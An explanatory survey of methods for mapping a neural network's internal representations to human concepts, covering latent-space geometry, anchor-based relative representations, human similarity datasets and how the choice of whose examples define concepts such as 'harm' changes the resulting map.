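# Whose examples define the coordinates when a model's concepts are mapped to human concepts

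## What it means to map a model's concepts to human ones

A neural network turns every input, whether a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers. Some patterns in those numbers may correspond to human concepts such as dog, promise or harm. Mapping a model's concepts to human ones means working out which pattern corresponds to which concept. The numbers are not labeled, so the people doing the mapping have to supply examples, such as pictures of dogs, a text and its translation, or sentences that do and do not describe harm. Other people would have supplied different examples.

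### Representations and latent spaces

A model's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers it computes for that input. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, imagines two image classifiers. One encodes a "fluffy Persian cat" as 512 numbers beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and the other as 2,048 numbers beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. If each number is a coordinate, a representation is a point in a space called a *latent space*. A network has a latent space at each layer, or stage of its computation, so anyone looking for a concept must also choose a layer.

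Training tends to place inputs that the task treats alike near one another, so cats end up close to other cats and away from cars. Maiorca therefore distinguishes distances, angles and neighbourhoods, which belong to the arrangement of the points, from coordinate values, which depend on the frame in which the model expresses that arrangement. Two models can have very similar arrangements but share no coordinates.

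### Why the axes are arbitrary

In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) showed this with a very small autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. They trained it on pictures of handwritten digits and compressed each picture to two numbers, so the whole latent space can be drawn as a flat plot. When they retrained the network from scratch several times, the clouds of points came out in different orientations, but the distances between points stayed roughly the same.

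A network's internal coordinates can be rotated without changing its output. Let *x* and *y* be two points and *R* a rotation. Then *Rx* · *Ry* = *x* · *y*, so the rotation preserves lengths and angles even though it changes nearly every coordinate. If the next stage of the network multiplies *x* by a table of weights *W*, a network holding *Rx* gets the same result with the weights *WR*⁻¹. Both versions do the task equally well, so which one training produces depends on its random starting point. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives the exact form for the transformer, the design behind most language models. In a transformer with a common type of normalisation, the outputs stay the same if one rotates the running list of numbers to which each layer adds, together with every weight table that reads from it or writes to it.

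This doesn't guarantee that two training runs will differ only by a rotation. Moschella and colleagues observed that angles stayed stable when the data and modelling choices were the same, and they made this the core assumption of their method. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested a similar assumption on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, each trained from a different random start. A tool that splits representations into candidate features was fitted to one copy. It reconstructed another copy's representations less accurately than always guessing their average would. Applying one rotation, fitted on a single batch of data, brought the tool's score back to within 0.025 of its score on the first copy (a perfect score is 1). The evidence covers only small models, and McCann says the idea still needs testing on models above ten billion parameters.

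A model's axes are not entirely arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models to see whether single axes in one model match single axes in another better than they would after a random rotation. For each axis of the second model, they found the best-correlated axis of the first, then checked the match on sentences they had held back. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is tiny, but the models' own axes matched better in all 12 pairs. The best rotation the researchers could find did far better than either.

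This is hard to reconcile with McCann's judgement that the rotation between copies is as good as random, which rested partly on its being as far from "no rotation" as a random rotation would be. That distance would be almost the same if the second copy had the first copy's axes in a different order, so it is a poor test for favoured axes. Matching the axes one by one is a better test. This makes little practical difference, because someone who finds "harm" on axis 412 of one model still can't expect to find it on axis 412 of the next. The relations between points do carry over, but using them requires some known points to start from.

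### How researchers measure a human concept space

A *human concept space* is a geometric summary that researchers build from people's judgements, usually of similarity, because people have no list of coordinates to read out.

In the oldest method, people rate how alike two items are, such as two colours. As Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, the ratings go into a table with a row and a column for each item, and multidimensional scaling is then used to find positions that put similar items close together. Ratings of colours yield the familiar colour wheel. The psychologist Amos Tversky objected in 1977 that human similarity does not behave like distance. Distance is the same in both directions, but people's judgements of similarity can change with the order of comparison and with the context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine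 Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts a partial reply from Robert Nosofsky, that geometry predicts judgements very well if its dimensions are stretched or shrunk to suit each context. With that change the method still works, but there is no longer a single human space for it to find.

Rating every pair also becomes unmanageable as the list of concepts grows, so many researchers now show three items and ask for the odd one out. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) contains the largest collection of these judgements, with 4.70 million from 12,340 people online. It covers 1,854 objects, which allow about 1.06 billion triplets. An algorithm found the numbers for each object that best predicted people's choices. The resulting space has 66 dimensions, most of them easy to name, such as "colourful"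 or "animal-related". It predicts about 64% of choices, while guessing would get a third right and disagreement between people limits any prediction to about 68%. The objects are all things one can photograph, so a space that included "harm" would need new judgements on new material.

The instructions people are given matter as much as the examples they are shown. Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, asked separate groups of students to judge the same 190 objects by appearance, by concept or by where they are found. A chick goes with a parrot when judged by concept, since both are birds, but with a tractor when judged by place, since both belong on a farm. Each instruction produced its own table of similarities.

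In a third method, people score each item on features that the researchers chose beforehand. For *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019) had 3,500 people rate 39,707 concepts on eleven features, covering six senses and five parts of the body used to act. Each axis therefore has a fixed meaning, but two concepts that differ only in some unlisted respect will look identical. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) collected ratings for 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each, with pairs such as "wooden table" and "data table". They concluded that ratings of a word on its own probably describe its dominant meaning. The dominant meaning may well differ from reader to reader.

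A model can take the same tests as people. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 35,000 triplet questions to each of 77 models, built a space from each model's answers and compared it with the human one. They used answers rather than internal numbers partly because there is no general way to tell which part of a model holds its knowledge of concepts. This allows a fair comparison of behaviour, but it doesn't show where in the network a concept lies, which anyone who wants to monitor or alter the concept has to know.

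### Two jobs that examples do

Moschella and colleagues use examples to fix coordinates. They pick a set of inputs, called *anchors*, and describe every other input by its similarity to each anchor instead of by the model's own axes. This description is called a *relative representation*, and rotating the space doesn't change it because they measure similarity by angle. If two spaces take different kinds of input, the anchors have to come in matched pairs, called *parallel anchors*; theirs were Amazon reviews in two languages. Nobody has to decide whether an anchor is an instance of any concept, but each anchor must stand for the same thing in both spaces, and together the anchors must cover the range of inputs. If two inputs differ only in a way that doesn't affect their similarity to any anchor, they get the same coordinates.

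Other examples define a single concept. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) uses them for concepts such as willingness. For each concept, the researchers prepared prompts for one-line stories in which a character shows it, and prompts for stories with the opposite behaviour. They ran both sets through the language model GPT-J-6B and derived a vector for the concept at each of the model's 28 layers. A vector computed from labelled positives and negatives is called a *concept direction*. It depends on the labels, so relabelling enough of the examples would change the direction.

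The same sentence can be used as an anchor or as a labeled example, which makes the two uses easy to confuse. "The nurse gave ten times the dose" is a reference point when used as an anchor, but placing it in a set labeled "harm" means someone has judged it to be an example of harm.

Anchors still reflect human purposes. Maiorca writes that the choice of which things to pair "is not neutral", because it encodes a task. Pairing photographs of cats with the word "cat" lets one search pictures by text, while pairing a photograph of a house with the same house in the style of Van Gogh lets one transfer a style. No method, however good, can use one set of pairs in place of the other.

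An alternative to shared coordinates is a *translation map*, a function that carries points of one space directly to points of another. McCann's rotation between two copies of a model is an example. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) fitted a map from a large vision model's representations towards human judgments. They used an affine transformation, which can rotate, stretch and shift a space but cannot bend it, and adjusted it until similarities in the new space approximated human odd-one-out choices on the THINGS objects. The adjusted model agreed with people on 61.7% of test triplets, against a ceiling of 66.67%.

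Each approach has drawbacks, as Maiorca explains. With common anchors, any number of models can join the same system one at a time, but the resulting coordinates are not native to any of them, so a model's later stages cannot use them without extra training or a conversion back. A translation map puts points directly into the target's own coordinates, but researchers must fit a new map for every pair of spaces. They must also choose, separately from the examples, how much freedom to give the function. A rotation and an affine transformation fitted to the same pairs will generally send a new point to different places.

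### The two problems behind the mapping, and an invented case

An *ontology* is the set of things and distinctions that a person or model uses to describe the world. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding what a human concept refers to in a model's ontology. It is hard because the model may divide the world differently, so a human concept may partly fit several of the model's distinctions or fit none of them.

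*Value specification* is the problem of stating what people want so that a model pursues it and not a substitute. Suppose people want less harm, but a developer links "harm" to a pattern in the model that actually corresponds to violent vocabulary. The model may then learn to avoid violent words without reducing harm.

In a hypothetical case, a team wants to find what in a language model corresponds to "harm", and it asks two groups for examples. Emergency doctors describe a missed stroke, a tenfold overdose, and a patient sent home with sepsis. Their examples of no harm include a surgeon opening a chest, despite the pain and blood involved. Social media moderators describe threats, a stolen intimate photograph, and a post urging a stranger to stop eating. Their harmless examples include a foul-mouthed quarrel between friends. The team computes a concept direction from each group's examples,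 and the two directions differ considerably.

The team cannot yet say why the two directions differ. The *items* differ, since one group wrote about wards and the other about posts. The *judges* differ too, and to separate the two effects the team would have to pool the descriptions and have both groups label all of them under the same instructions. The *fitting method* could also matter, because another way of computing a direction from the same labels might bring the two directions closer together or push them further apart. If the team wanted to carry either direction over to a second model, it would also have to choose items to serve as anchors.

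The gap may remain even after the team does all this. Doctors and moderators may be using one word for two concepts that the model keeps separate. Or there may be a single concept, and each group knows only the part of it that comes up in its work. If the two groups' examples give different maps, it is still an open question what the difference shows, and whether it is about the model, the doctors or the moderators.

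## Deciding whose concepts to map to

A mapping's *reference group* is the people whose examples, labels or similarity judgements stand for "human". The team in the invented case had two reference groups, doctors and moderators, and knew who they were. Most published mappings have one, and often nobody deliberately chose its members. They are whoever took a paid online task, worked on a classification scheme or wrote the text that a computer later processed.

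### Raters, experts and writers

The most direct method is to ask people, and the largest collections do this through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Hebart and colleagues recruited all 12,340 people who made their odd-one-out judgements there. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, which reuses the data, reports that the group included 6,619 women and 4,400 men, and that the mean age was about 37, excluding the 5,170 people who gave no age. The objects they judged came from a list meant to represent American English.

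Roads and Love (2020), in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, did the same for 50,000 photographs that researchers commonly use to test image classifiers, producing a collection known as ImageNet-HSJ. They paid 5,572 Mechanical Turk workers about $8 an hour to look at one photograph surrounded by eight others and pick the two most like it, which yielded 384,277 completed trials. To catch careless workers, they sometimes put a mirror image of the central photograph among the eight and threw out a session if the worker missed it too often.

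Other sets come from the United States alone. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) relies on similarity tables from about 1,200 American workers. Each table covers the 7,140 pairs among 120 images, with about ten judgements per pair. For *Words are all you need* (2022), researchers collected data from 1,492 people, accepting only US residents who had completed more than 5,000 earlier tasks with a 99% approval rate. These practised online workers may well judge fruit and birds as their neighbours do, but researchers did not select them to represent humanity.

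Experts are a second source, because in some fields they have already written down hierarchies of concepts. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) compared models with such hierarchies in *Abstraction Alignment*. They added up the probabilities a model gives to related answers, so "flower" gets the sum for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities at one level, H = −Σ *p* log *p*, and calculated how much of it disappears one level up. If a model divides all its probability among three species of tree, the uncertainty disappears completely at the level of "tree", so the model and the hierarchy group these species in the same way.

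The score depends on who drew up the hierarchy. Suppose a model gives a photograph a 60% chance of being a shark, 20% a whale and 20% a dolphin, which is an entropy of 1.37 bits. The hierarchy for CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, puts sharks under fish and the other two under aquatic mammals. One level up, the split is 60 to 40, or 0.97 bits, so moving up removes only 29% of the uncertainty. A hierarchy that grouped all three as large sea animals would remove all of it. Boggust and colleagues point out that the biological division is hard to see in pictures 32 pixels wide. The same hierarchy has a class called "vehicles 2" only because every class had to have exactly five members.

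Their medical test found faults in the experts' own scheme. Four specialists examined hospital records that staff had labelled with ICD-9, a World Health Organization classification with 21,116 entries in the version used. They noticed many codes for "other" and "unspecified" conditions, a weakness the WHO addressed in the next edition. Hospitals also use these codes to justify bills to insurers, so the scheme serves record-keeping as well as medicine. It covers injuries and poisoning, which would suit the doctors in the invented case, but has no obvious place for a stolen intimate photograph. Boggust and colleagues add that doctors form their own distinctions through training and practice, so a model can match the official standard without matching any particular doctor.

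The third source is existing text, such as encyclopedia articles, film subtitles or photo captions. Software gives each word a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. This needs no raters, and it covers words like "harm" that are hard to photograph. But text contains what people know about dogs only as far as they write it down, as Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan acknowledge in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (2020). The choice of text also matters. When they compared embeddings of the same English words from two collections of text, the average match was only 0.53, where 1 would be perfect. "Thirty" scored 0.98 and "rustle" 0.

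Which concepts count as similar also depends on whether drawings or words are compared. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.6 billion sketches from an online game in which players have 20 seconds to draw one of 344 concepts. For each concept, it ranked all the others by how similar the drawings were, and again by how similar the words were. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.098, so they barely agreed. In the drawing ranking for a slice of pizza, triangles came first and whole pizzas came 284th.

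### How much people in one country differ

A research team that takes all its raters from one country still has to decide which of them to follow. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Half judged ten animals, including finch, penguin, seal and whale, and half judged ten politicians, including Abraham Lincoln, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren. Each person got one target and compared it with all 36 pairs of the other nine items, answering questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Everyone saw each question twice and also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Everyone with the same target got the same items and instructions, so consistent differences in their answers must come from the judges.

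People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing. Marti and colleagues put agreement between people at 50% on average, with a range of 33% to 62% across concepts. When a question has only two answers, random pairs from a large group agree at least about half the time, so the 33% must be on some other scale, perhaps one corrected for chance. Their conclusion that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree therefore can't be quite right.

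Their second analysis is better evidence. It uses a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process to group people who answer alike, without fixing the number of groups beforehand. Each person joins an existing group with a probability proportional to its size, or starts a new group with a small probability, which keeps the number of groups low. The model balances this preference for few groups against how well the grouping predicts the answers. It allows for occasional slips within a group, at a rate the researchers set from the 88% figure, so a new group appears only when it explains differences larger than carelessness would produce.

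In a sample of about 100 people per concept, the model found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. To estimate how many variants they had missed, the researchers used a formula that ecologists use to count species. In its basic form, it adds roughly *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number observed, where *f*₁ is the number of variants held by only one person in the sample and *f*₂ the number held by two. If many variants turn up only once, the sample probably missed many more. The estimated totals for the whole population ranged from about 5 to 50 variants per concept. Two people chosen at random had a 14% to 70% chance of holding the same variant of an animal concept, and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician.

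People guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, whether the true figure was 80% or close to zero. Their guesses rose only on questions where nearly everyone agreed.

A second experiment used a different method and produced similar numbers. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the same animals and politicians, and 1,000 others said whether each adjective applied. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful. The model found 6 to 11 variants for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians.

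The exact counts are less reliable than the finding that there is more than one variant. A clustering model will divide people into groups even if they differ only gradually, and with more questions it might well find more groups. The participants were also fairly alike, as Marti and colleagues note, so a broader population could vary more. Nobody has run this test on "harm", but the word is contested, so people's concepts of it probably vary more like their concepts of the politicians than like their concepts of a finch.

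### What an average produces

Researchers usually pool their raters' answers into a single space. This cancels out individual mistakes, but it also merges the different versions of a concept that people hold. Suppose three equally large groups say whether seals are graceful, clever and friendly. The first group says yes only to graceful and clever, the second only to clever and friendly, and the third only to graceful and friendly. Each adjective gets two thirds of the votes, so the pooled answers describe seals as having all three qualities, which nobody believes. Marti and colleagues cite the psychologists Tucker and Messick, who warned in 1963 that the "average person" may not resemble any actual participant.

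The odd-one-out data give an idea of how much pooling loses. When Hebart and colleagues showed the same people the same triplets again, the limit on prediction was 86%, compared with 68% across different people. The 86% is probably an overestimate, because the repeats came after only 16 to 20 other questions and people may have remembered their answers. Even so, much of what looks like noise in the pooled space is likely to be stable differences between people. Nobody can check this for individual ImageNet-HSJ questions, because only one person answered each.

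People agree much more on other kinds of question. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) had 253 speakers of eight languages rate how strongly they associated 207 basic concepts with 13 dimensions, such as colour, smell, number and emotion. About 66% of the variation in the ratings was common to all participants, and only 4% was specific to a language. Rating how strongly "sun" is associated with colour probably depends less on personal taste than deciding whether a seal is more like a whale or a penguin. An average of ratings like these describes most people fairly well.

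### Differences between languages

If a word and its translation mean the same thing, words close to the first should translate into words close to the second. Thompson and colleagues used this idea to compare 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. For each word, they took the 100 most similar words in one language, translated them, and correlated the similarities in the two languages. They repeated this in the other direction and averaged the two results into a score. The English "beautiful" is close to "colourful" (similarity 0.55) and "love" (0.53), but the French "beau" is much further from "multicolore" (0.22) and "aimer" (0.32), which lowers the score.

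Number words, words for time and common family terms matched best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, which is fairly high given that English scored only 0.53 against itself, but "branch" scored 0.12. Concrete words matched no better than abstract ones, which is surprising if languages simply label a world that everyone sees the same way. Languages matched better when their speakers had similar cultures, even after the researchers allowed for geography and shared history. However, the scores are a rough guide to meaning. For 201 pairs of Dutch and English words, they correlated at only 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar the translations were.

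Later studies agree only in part. Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings do vary less than abstract ones across 35 languages. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared 196 basic concepts in 81 languages and found that languages agree more on social and cultural meanings than on nature and motion. But they counted numerals as social and cultural, so part of the contrast may come from the good match between number words that Thompson and colleagues had found. Agreement was low everywhere, with an average correlation of about 0.09 between two languages' tables of similarities. These figures come from two language models processing single words, and Wang and colleagues leave testing the pattern on human judgements to future work.

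Some of the disagreement between studies may come from the choice of anchors. Fu and colleagues compared about 1,000 concepts in 53 languages using different sets of anchor words, while keeping the languages and embeddings the same. The average similarity between languages, on a transformed correlation scale, was 0.63 when the anchors represented the study's 13 dimensions, 0.42 when they were the whole vocabulary, and 0.33 when they were each concept's 100 nearest neighbours. The 13 dimensions also did better than almost all of 10,000 random sets of the same size, so having few dimensions doesn't explain the result. The degree to which speakers of different languages appear to share concepts therefore depends partly on the items used to measure it.

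How well examples capture differences between countries also seems to depend on the medium. Pera and colleagues compared countries by their sketches and by the words for the same concepts in their main languages, then checked both against the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. The sketches matched the survey 32% better than the words did. But the comparison favours sketches, because two countries with the same main language, such as Mexico and Argentina, get identical words however different the countries are. The sketches' reference group is also skewed, since 41% of them came from the United States.

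### One person in different contexts

Using one person's judgements wouldn't produce a fixed set of similarities either, because judgements shift with context, as Tversky objected. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made a more general objection in 1972: things can be alike in many respects, so no single definition covers similarity. Roads and Love give the example of a beer bottle, which is like a cigarette because both have a legal minimum age and like a soda because both are drinks.

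In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, published in April 2026, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues measured how much context matters when a model predicts such judgements. They turned the ImageNet-HSJ data into odd-one-out questions, each with an extra picture as context. One question shows a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. When the context picture is a deer, people pick the canoe as the odd one out, leaving the two pictures with animals. A model that ignores the context picks the dog, leaving the two vehicles.

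Their method keeps each image's representation fixed but changes how the model compares images. A small network turns the context picture *c* into a table of weights *A*_c, and the similarity of images *i* and *j* becomes *x*_iᵀ*A*_c*x*_j, so features that matter in that context count for more. They tried this on six image models, including some already retrained on human judgements. In one of these, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 68.5%.

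Some of this gain comes from how Born and colleagues built the questions. Each triplet contains the two images a person picked as most like the context picture, plus one the person did not pick, which counts as the odd one out. The two chosen images need not resemble each other, as the researchers acknowledge, so a model without the context picture is bound to get some questions wrong. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction fits Kim and colleagues' finding that students sorted the same objects differently under different instructions. A fixed map can at best describe people in an average context, or in the one the experimenters happened to create.

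### Whether people need to share concepts at all

People who differ this much can still work together, for example in running hospitals. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021) argue in *Avoiding Conflict* that communication may not require shared concepts. On their view, compatible concepts are enough, meaning concepts that don't clash in the conversation at hand.

They tested the idea with sets of embeddings trained on different texts, each standing for a speaker with a different background. They broke each set down into separate dimensions and kept those that best reproduced human similarity ratings for a list of word pairs, rather than following the usual practice of keeping those that account for most of the variation. The embeddings then matched the ratings better, but the spaces as a whole did not consistently line up better with one another. Choosing dimensions that had no correlation with each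 other could also bring two spaces closer together. If people are like these embeddings, two speakers could agree on every comparison that comes up and still organise the rest of their concepts differently.

This would help explain why participants in the study by Marti and colleagues were so unaware of their differences, since ordinary conversation would rarely expose them. But the evidence comes from models of text, not from people talking. The argument also holds only for some uses of a map, such as searching photographs or asking a chatbot to explain a diagnosis, where a user who gets a strange result can rephrase the question. It doesn't hold for a monitor that scans a model's internal numbers for "harm" and blocks whatever scores too high. If the monitor relies on the moderators' examples and misses an overdose, no doctor is there to object. The monitor's decision also matters most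 in borderline cases, where people are most likely to differ.

### One group, an average or several maps

The simplest option is to choose one group and say which it is. This suits a tool with a well-defined set of users, such as software for emergency departments, where doctors are the natural choice. It also makes errors easier to trace, because the team knows whose examples to check. But even people in the same profession are likely to use several variants of a concept, and the map may not work for anyone outside that profession.

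A pooled average suits concepts on which people largely agree, such as numbers. To check whether people agree on a concept, a team has to ask several people the same questions and ask each person some of them more than once. Otherwise it can't tell disagreement from carelessness. Most large similarity collections have one answer per question, so they are of limited use for this check.

Separate maps keep the differences visible but require more judgements. Ten spaces as detailed as the pooled one from Hebart and colleagues, built in the same way, would take 47 million. The team must also decide how to divide people up. They could do it by language, but language accounted for only 4% of the variation in the ratings that Fu and colleagues collected, while about 30% was neither common to everyone nor specific to a language. Some of that 30% is noise, but some probably reflects differences between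 speakers of the same language. Grouping people by their answers, as Marti and colleagues did, would capture more of these differences. Someone would still have to decide which map applies when two conflict, and for "harm" that conflict is partly a disagreement about values. Separate maps are still the safer starting point for a contested concept, because a team can average them later but can't recover the groups from an average.

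## Using shared examples as coordinates

Once a team has chosen a reference group and collected its examples, it can use them as anchors, fixed points for locating every other input. Moschella and colleagues devised this method in 2022 so that parts of separately trained networks could work together. The anchors determine which inputs count as similar, so the choice of whose examples to use is not neutral, even though nobody has to label them.

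### From an input to its anchor coordinates

The team starts with a list of *m* anchors in a fixed order. It runs each one through the model and keeps the representations *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₘ. It then runs the input it wants to describe through the same model, which gives a representation *x*, and computes the cosine similarity between *x* and each anchor:

cos(*x*, *a*) = (*x* · *a*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*a*‖)

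This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The relative representation is the list of these values:

*r*(*x*) = (cos(*x*, *a*₁), cos(*x*, *a*₂), …, cos(*x*, *a*ₘ))

With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 numbers, however many numbers the model itself uses. To add a second model, the team runs the same anchors (or their partners, if the anchors are parallel) through it in the same order. The seventeenth number is then the input's similarity to the seventeenth anchor in both models.

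Suppose one model represents an input as (3, 4) and two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 2). The cosines between the input and the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. A second model has the same points, rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise and doubled in scale, so it represents the input as (−8, 6) and the anchors as (0, 2) and (−4, 0). The coordinates are different, but the cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8. Reflecting the points also leaves the cosines unchanged.

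Shifting all the points changes the angles between their vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding 10 to every coordinate gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which point in nearly the same direction and have a cosine of 0.995. Moschella and colleagues note that networks commonly include steps that centre their representations, which limits this problem. Stretching a space more in one direction than in others also changes the angles, and such uneven spaces are common in transformers.

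### How anchors set distances

Cosine similarity ignores length, so one can scale every representation to length 1 without changing the result. The cosine then becomes the simple product *x* · *a*, and two inputs *x* and *y* differ on one anchor's coordinate by (*x* − *y*) · *a*. Squaring these differences and adding them up over all the anchors gives the squared distance between the inputs:

‖*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)‖² = (*x* − *y*)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *y*), where *M* = Σ *aa*ᵀ

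*M* is a table of weights that depends only on the anchors. Differences along a direction count heavily if many anchors point along it, and not at all if every anchor is at right angles to it. Each anchor contributes exactly one unit of weight, so the anchors' positions determine how the weight is divided among directions.

The effect appears even in two dimensions, for example with two points at +60° and −60° on a circle of radius 1. With anchors at 0° and 10°, the first point has coordinates 0.50 and 0.64 and the second has 0.50 and 0.34, so they are 0.30 apart. With anchors at 0° and 90°, the first has coordinates 0.50 and 0.87 and the second has 0.50 and −0.87, so they are 1.73 apart. This matches their distance in the original plane because anchors at right angles give every direction equal weight. When the anchors are only 10° apart, differences along the direction midway between them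 get about 130 times the weight of differences perpendicular to it.

The two anchor sets could come from the doctors and the moderators in the invented case. The horizontal direction stands for how medical a text is, and the vertical direction for how hostile it is, with kind texts at the bottom. The doctors supply a report of a missed stroke (0°) and a report of a tenfold overdose (10°). The moderators supply a post about a crash diet (0°) and a threat (90°). The team then uses each set to compare three new texts: a cruel message to a patient (+60°), a kind message to the same patient (−60°) and a hospital discharge note (0°).

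| Pair of texts | Doctors' anchors | Moderators' anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Cruel message and kind message | 0.30 | 1.73 |
| Cruel message and discharge note | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The text most like the cruel message is the kind one under the doctors' anchors, but the discharge note under the moderators' anchors. The doctors' result arises because they supplied two texts that barely differ in hostility, not because they judged that cruelty doesn't matter. Nobody labelled anything and the method was the same both times, so the disagreement comes entirely from the texts each group supplied.

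If the team combines the two sets, it adds their tables of weights. Adding anchors never makes a distance smaller, so the combined set keeps every distinction that either group's anchors make, which is an advantage over averaging people's answers. But a large group can outweigh a small one. With equal numbers of anchors, the cruel message is 1.76 from the kind one and 1.17 from the discharge note, so the moderators' ordering holds. If the doctors supply more than about seven anchors for each one from the moderators, in the same positions, the order reverses. If the team thinks the groups should count equally, it can divide each group's weights by that group's number of anchors.

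How much this matters depends on what the team does with the coordinates. The doctors' anchors lose no information in this example, because the team can work out the original position from the two cosines. A classifier trained on the coordinates can learn to magnify the small difference between the cruel message and the kind one. A search for the most similar texts, or an alarm for anything close to a known case, uses the distances directly, so it will give different answers with different anchors. Noise can also hide small differences more easily than large ones.

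Comparing two models will not reveal the problem. If the second model's space is a rotated copy of the first model's, its table of weights rotates too, so both models give the same distances and place the cruel message closest to the kind one. Most experiments with anchors measure this agreement between models, so good results don't show that another group's anchors would have produced the same distances.

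### How many anchors, and which ones

In their main test with words, Moschella and colleagues compared FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of English word embeddings trained on different data. They took about 20,000 words that appear in both and picked 300 at random as anchors. For each word, they took its anchor coordinates in one space and ranked the words in the other space by how similar their anchor coordinates were. The score for a word is 1 if the same word comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The average was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, compared with 0 when they used the original coordinates.

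The words' neighbours matched less well. The researchers compared each word's ten nearest neighbours in the two spaces, dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. The averages were 0.34 and 0.39, or about five or six shared words out of ten. A word can therefore nearly always be matched to itself in the other space, even though about half of its nearest neighbours differ. For a concept like "harm", the neighbours matter most because they show which other things the model treats as similar.

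The number of anchors matters most when it is small. Moschella and colleagues found that accuracy on an image task rose steadily with the number of anchors when they left the underlying model unchanged. With fewer anchors than the representation has dimensions, some directions must get no weight. This may explain some weak results in their tests of *stitching*, in which a classifier trained on one model's anchor coordinates is used on another's. Classifiers trained on RexNet, the only image model with more dimensions than there were anchors, scored between 53 and 60 out of 100 on other models' coordinates. Every other combination of different models scored between 75 and 85. But RexNet also has a different design from the other three models, which could explain part of the gap.

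Moschella and colleagues also tried four ways of picking the anchors: choosing them at random, choosing each new anchor to be as far as possible from those already chosen (farthest-point sampling), choosing the words closest to the centres of clusters, and choosing frequent words. The first three gave almost identical scores on the word test. On a similar test with photographs, farthest-point sampling did better than random choice, scoring 0.37 and 0.39 against 0.27 and 0.30. The researchers call the results comparable across rules, which is fair for the words but less so for the photographs.

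In *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization*, Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues (2024) found a clearer benefit from choosing anchors carefully. They wanted one device to send its internal representations to another device with a different model, using as few numbers as possible. They divided the sender's latent space into one cluster per anchor, picked five images from each cluster and used their average as the anchor. On a task with 200 kinds of image, these anchors beat random ones in almost all their experiments, and accuracy rose with the number of anchors.

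Averaging over clusters spreads the anchors across the space, so differences in most directions get some weight. But the clusters come from one model's representations, so that model determines which differences the anchors cover. This is reasonable for letting two devices exchange what they already represent, but partly circular as a test of whether a model distinguishes what people distinguish. Suppose the sender's model puts cruel and kind messages in the same cluster. An average of five texts from that cluster would blur the difference, whereas a moderator choosing the anchors would have included one of each.

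### Learned anchors and other measures of similarity

An anchor can be a weighted average of many examples rather than a single real one. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, May 2026) uses anchors of this kind. The weights are learned and are the same for every model, so each anchor is the same mixture of examples in all of them. The learning procedure favors anchors that are spread over the data, are close to right angles with one another and have lengths near 1. One version also favors anchors that give the same input similar coordinates in different models. The weights are learned without the model used for testing.

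Svendsen and colleagues also replaced cosine similarity with a *whitened inner product*:

*s*(*x*, *a*) = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*a* − *μ*)

*μ* is the average representation, and Σ is the covariance, a table of how much the representations vary in each direction and how those variations go together. Subtracting *μ* centres the data, and Σ⁻¹ rescales it so that it varies equally in every direction. Shifting or stretching a model's whole space therefore leaves the result approximately unchanged. The match isn't exact because the researchers adjust Σ slightly to keep the calculation stable.

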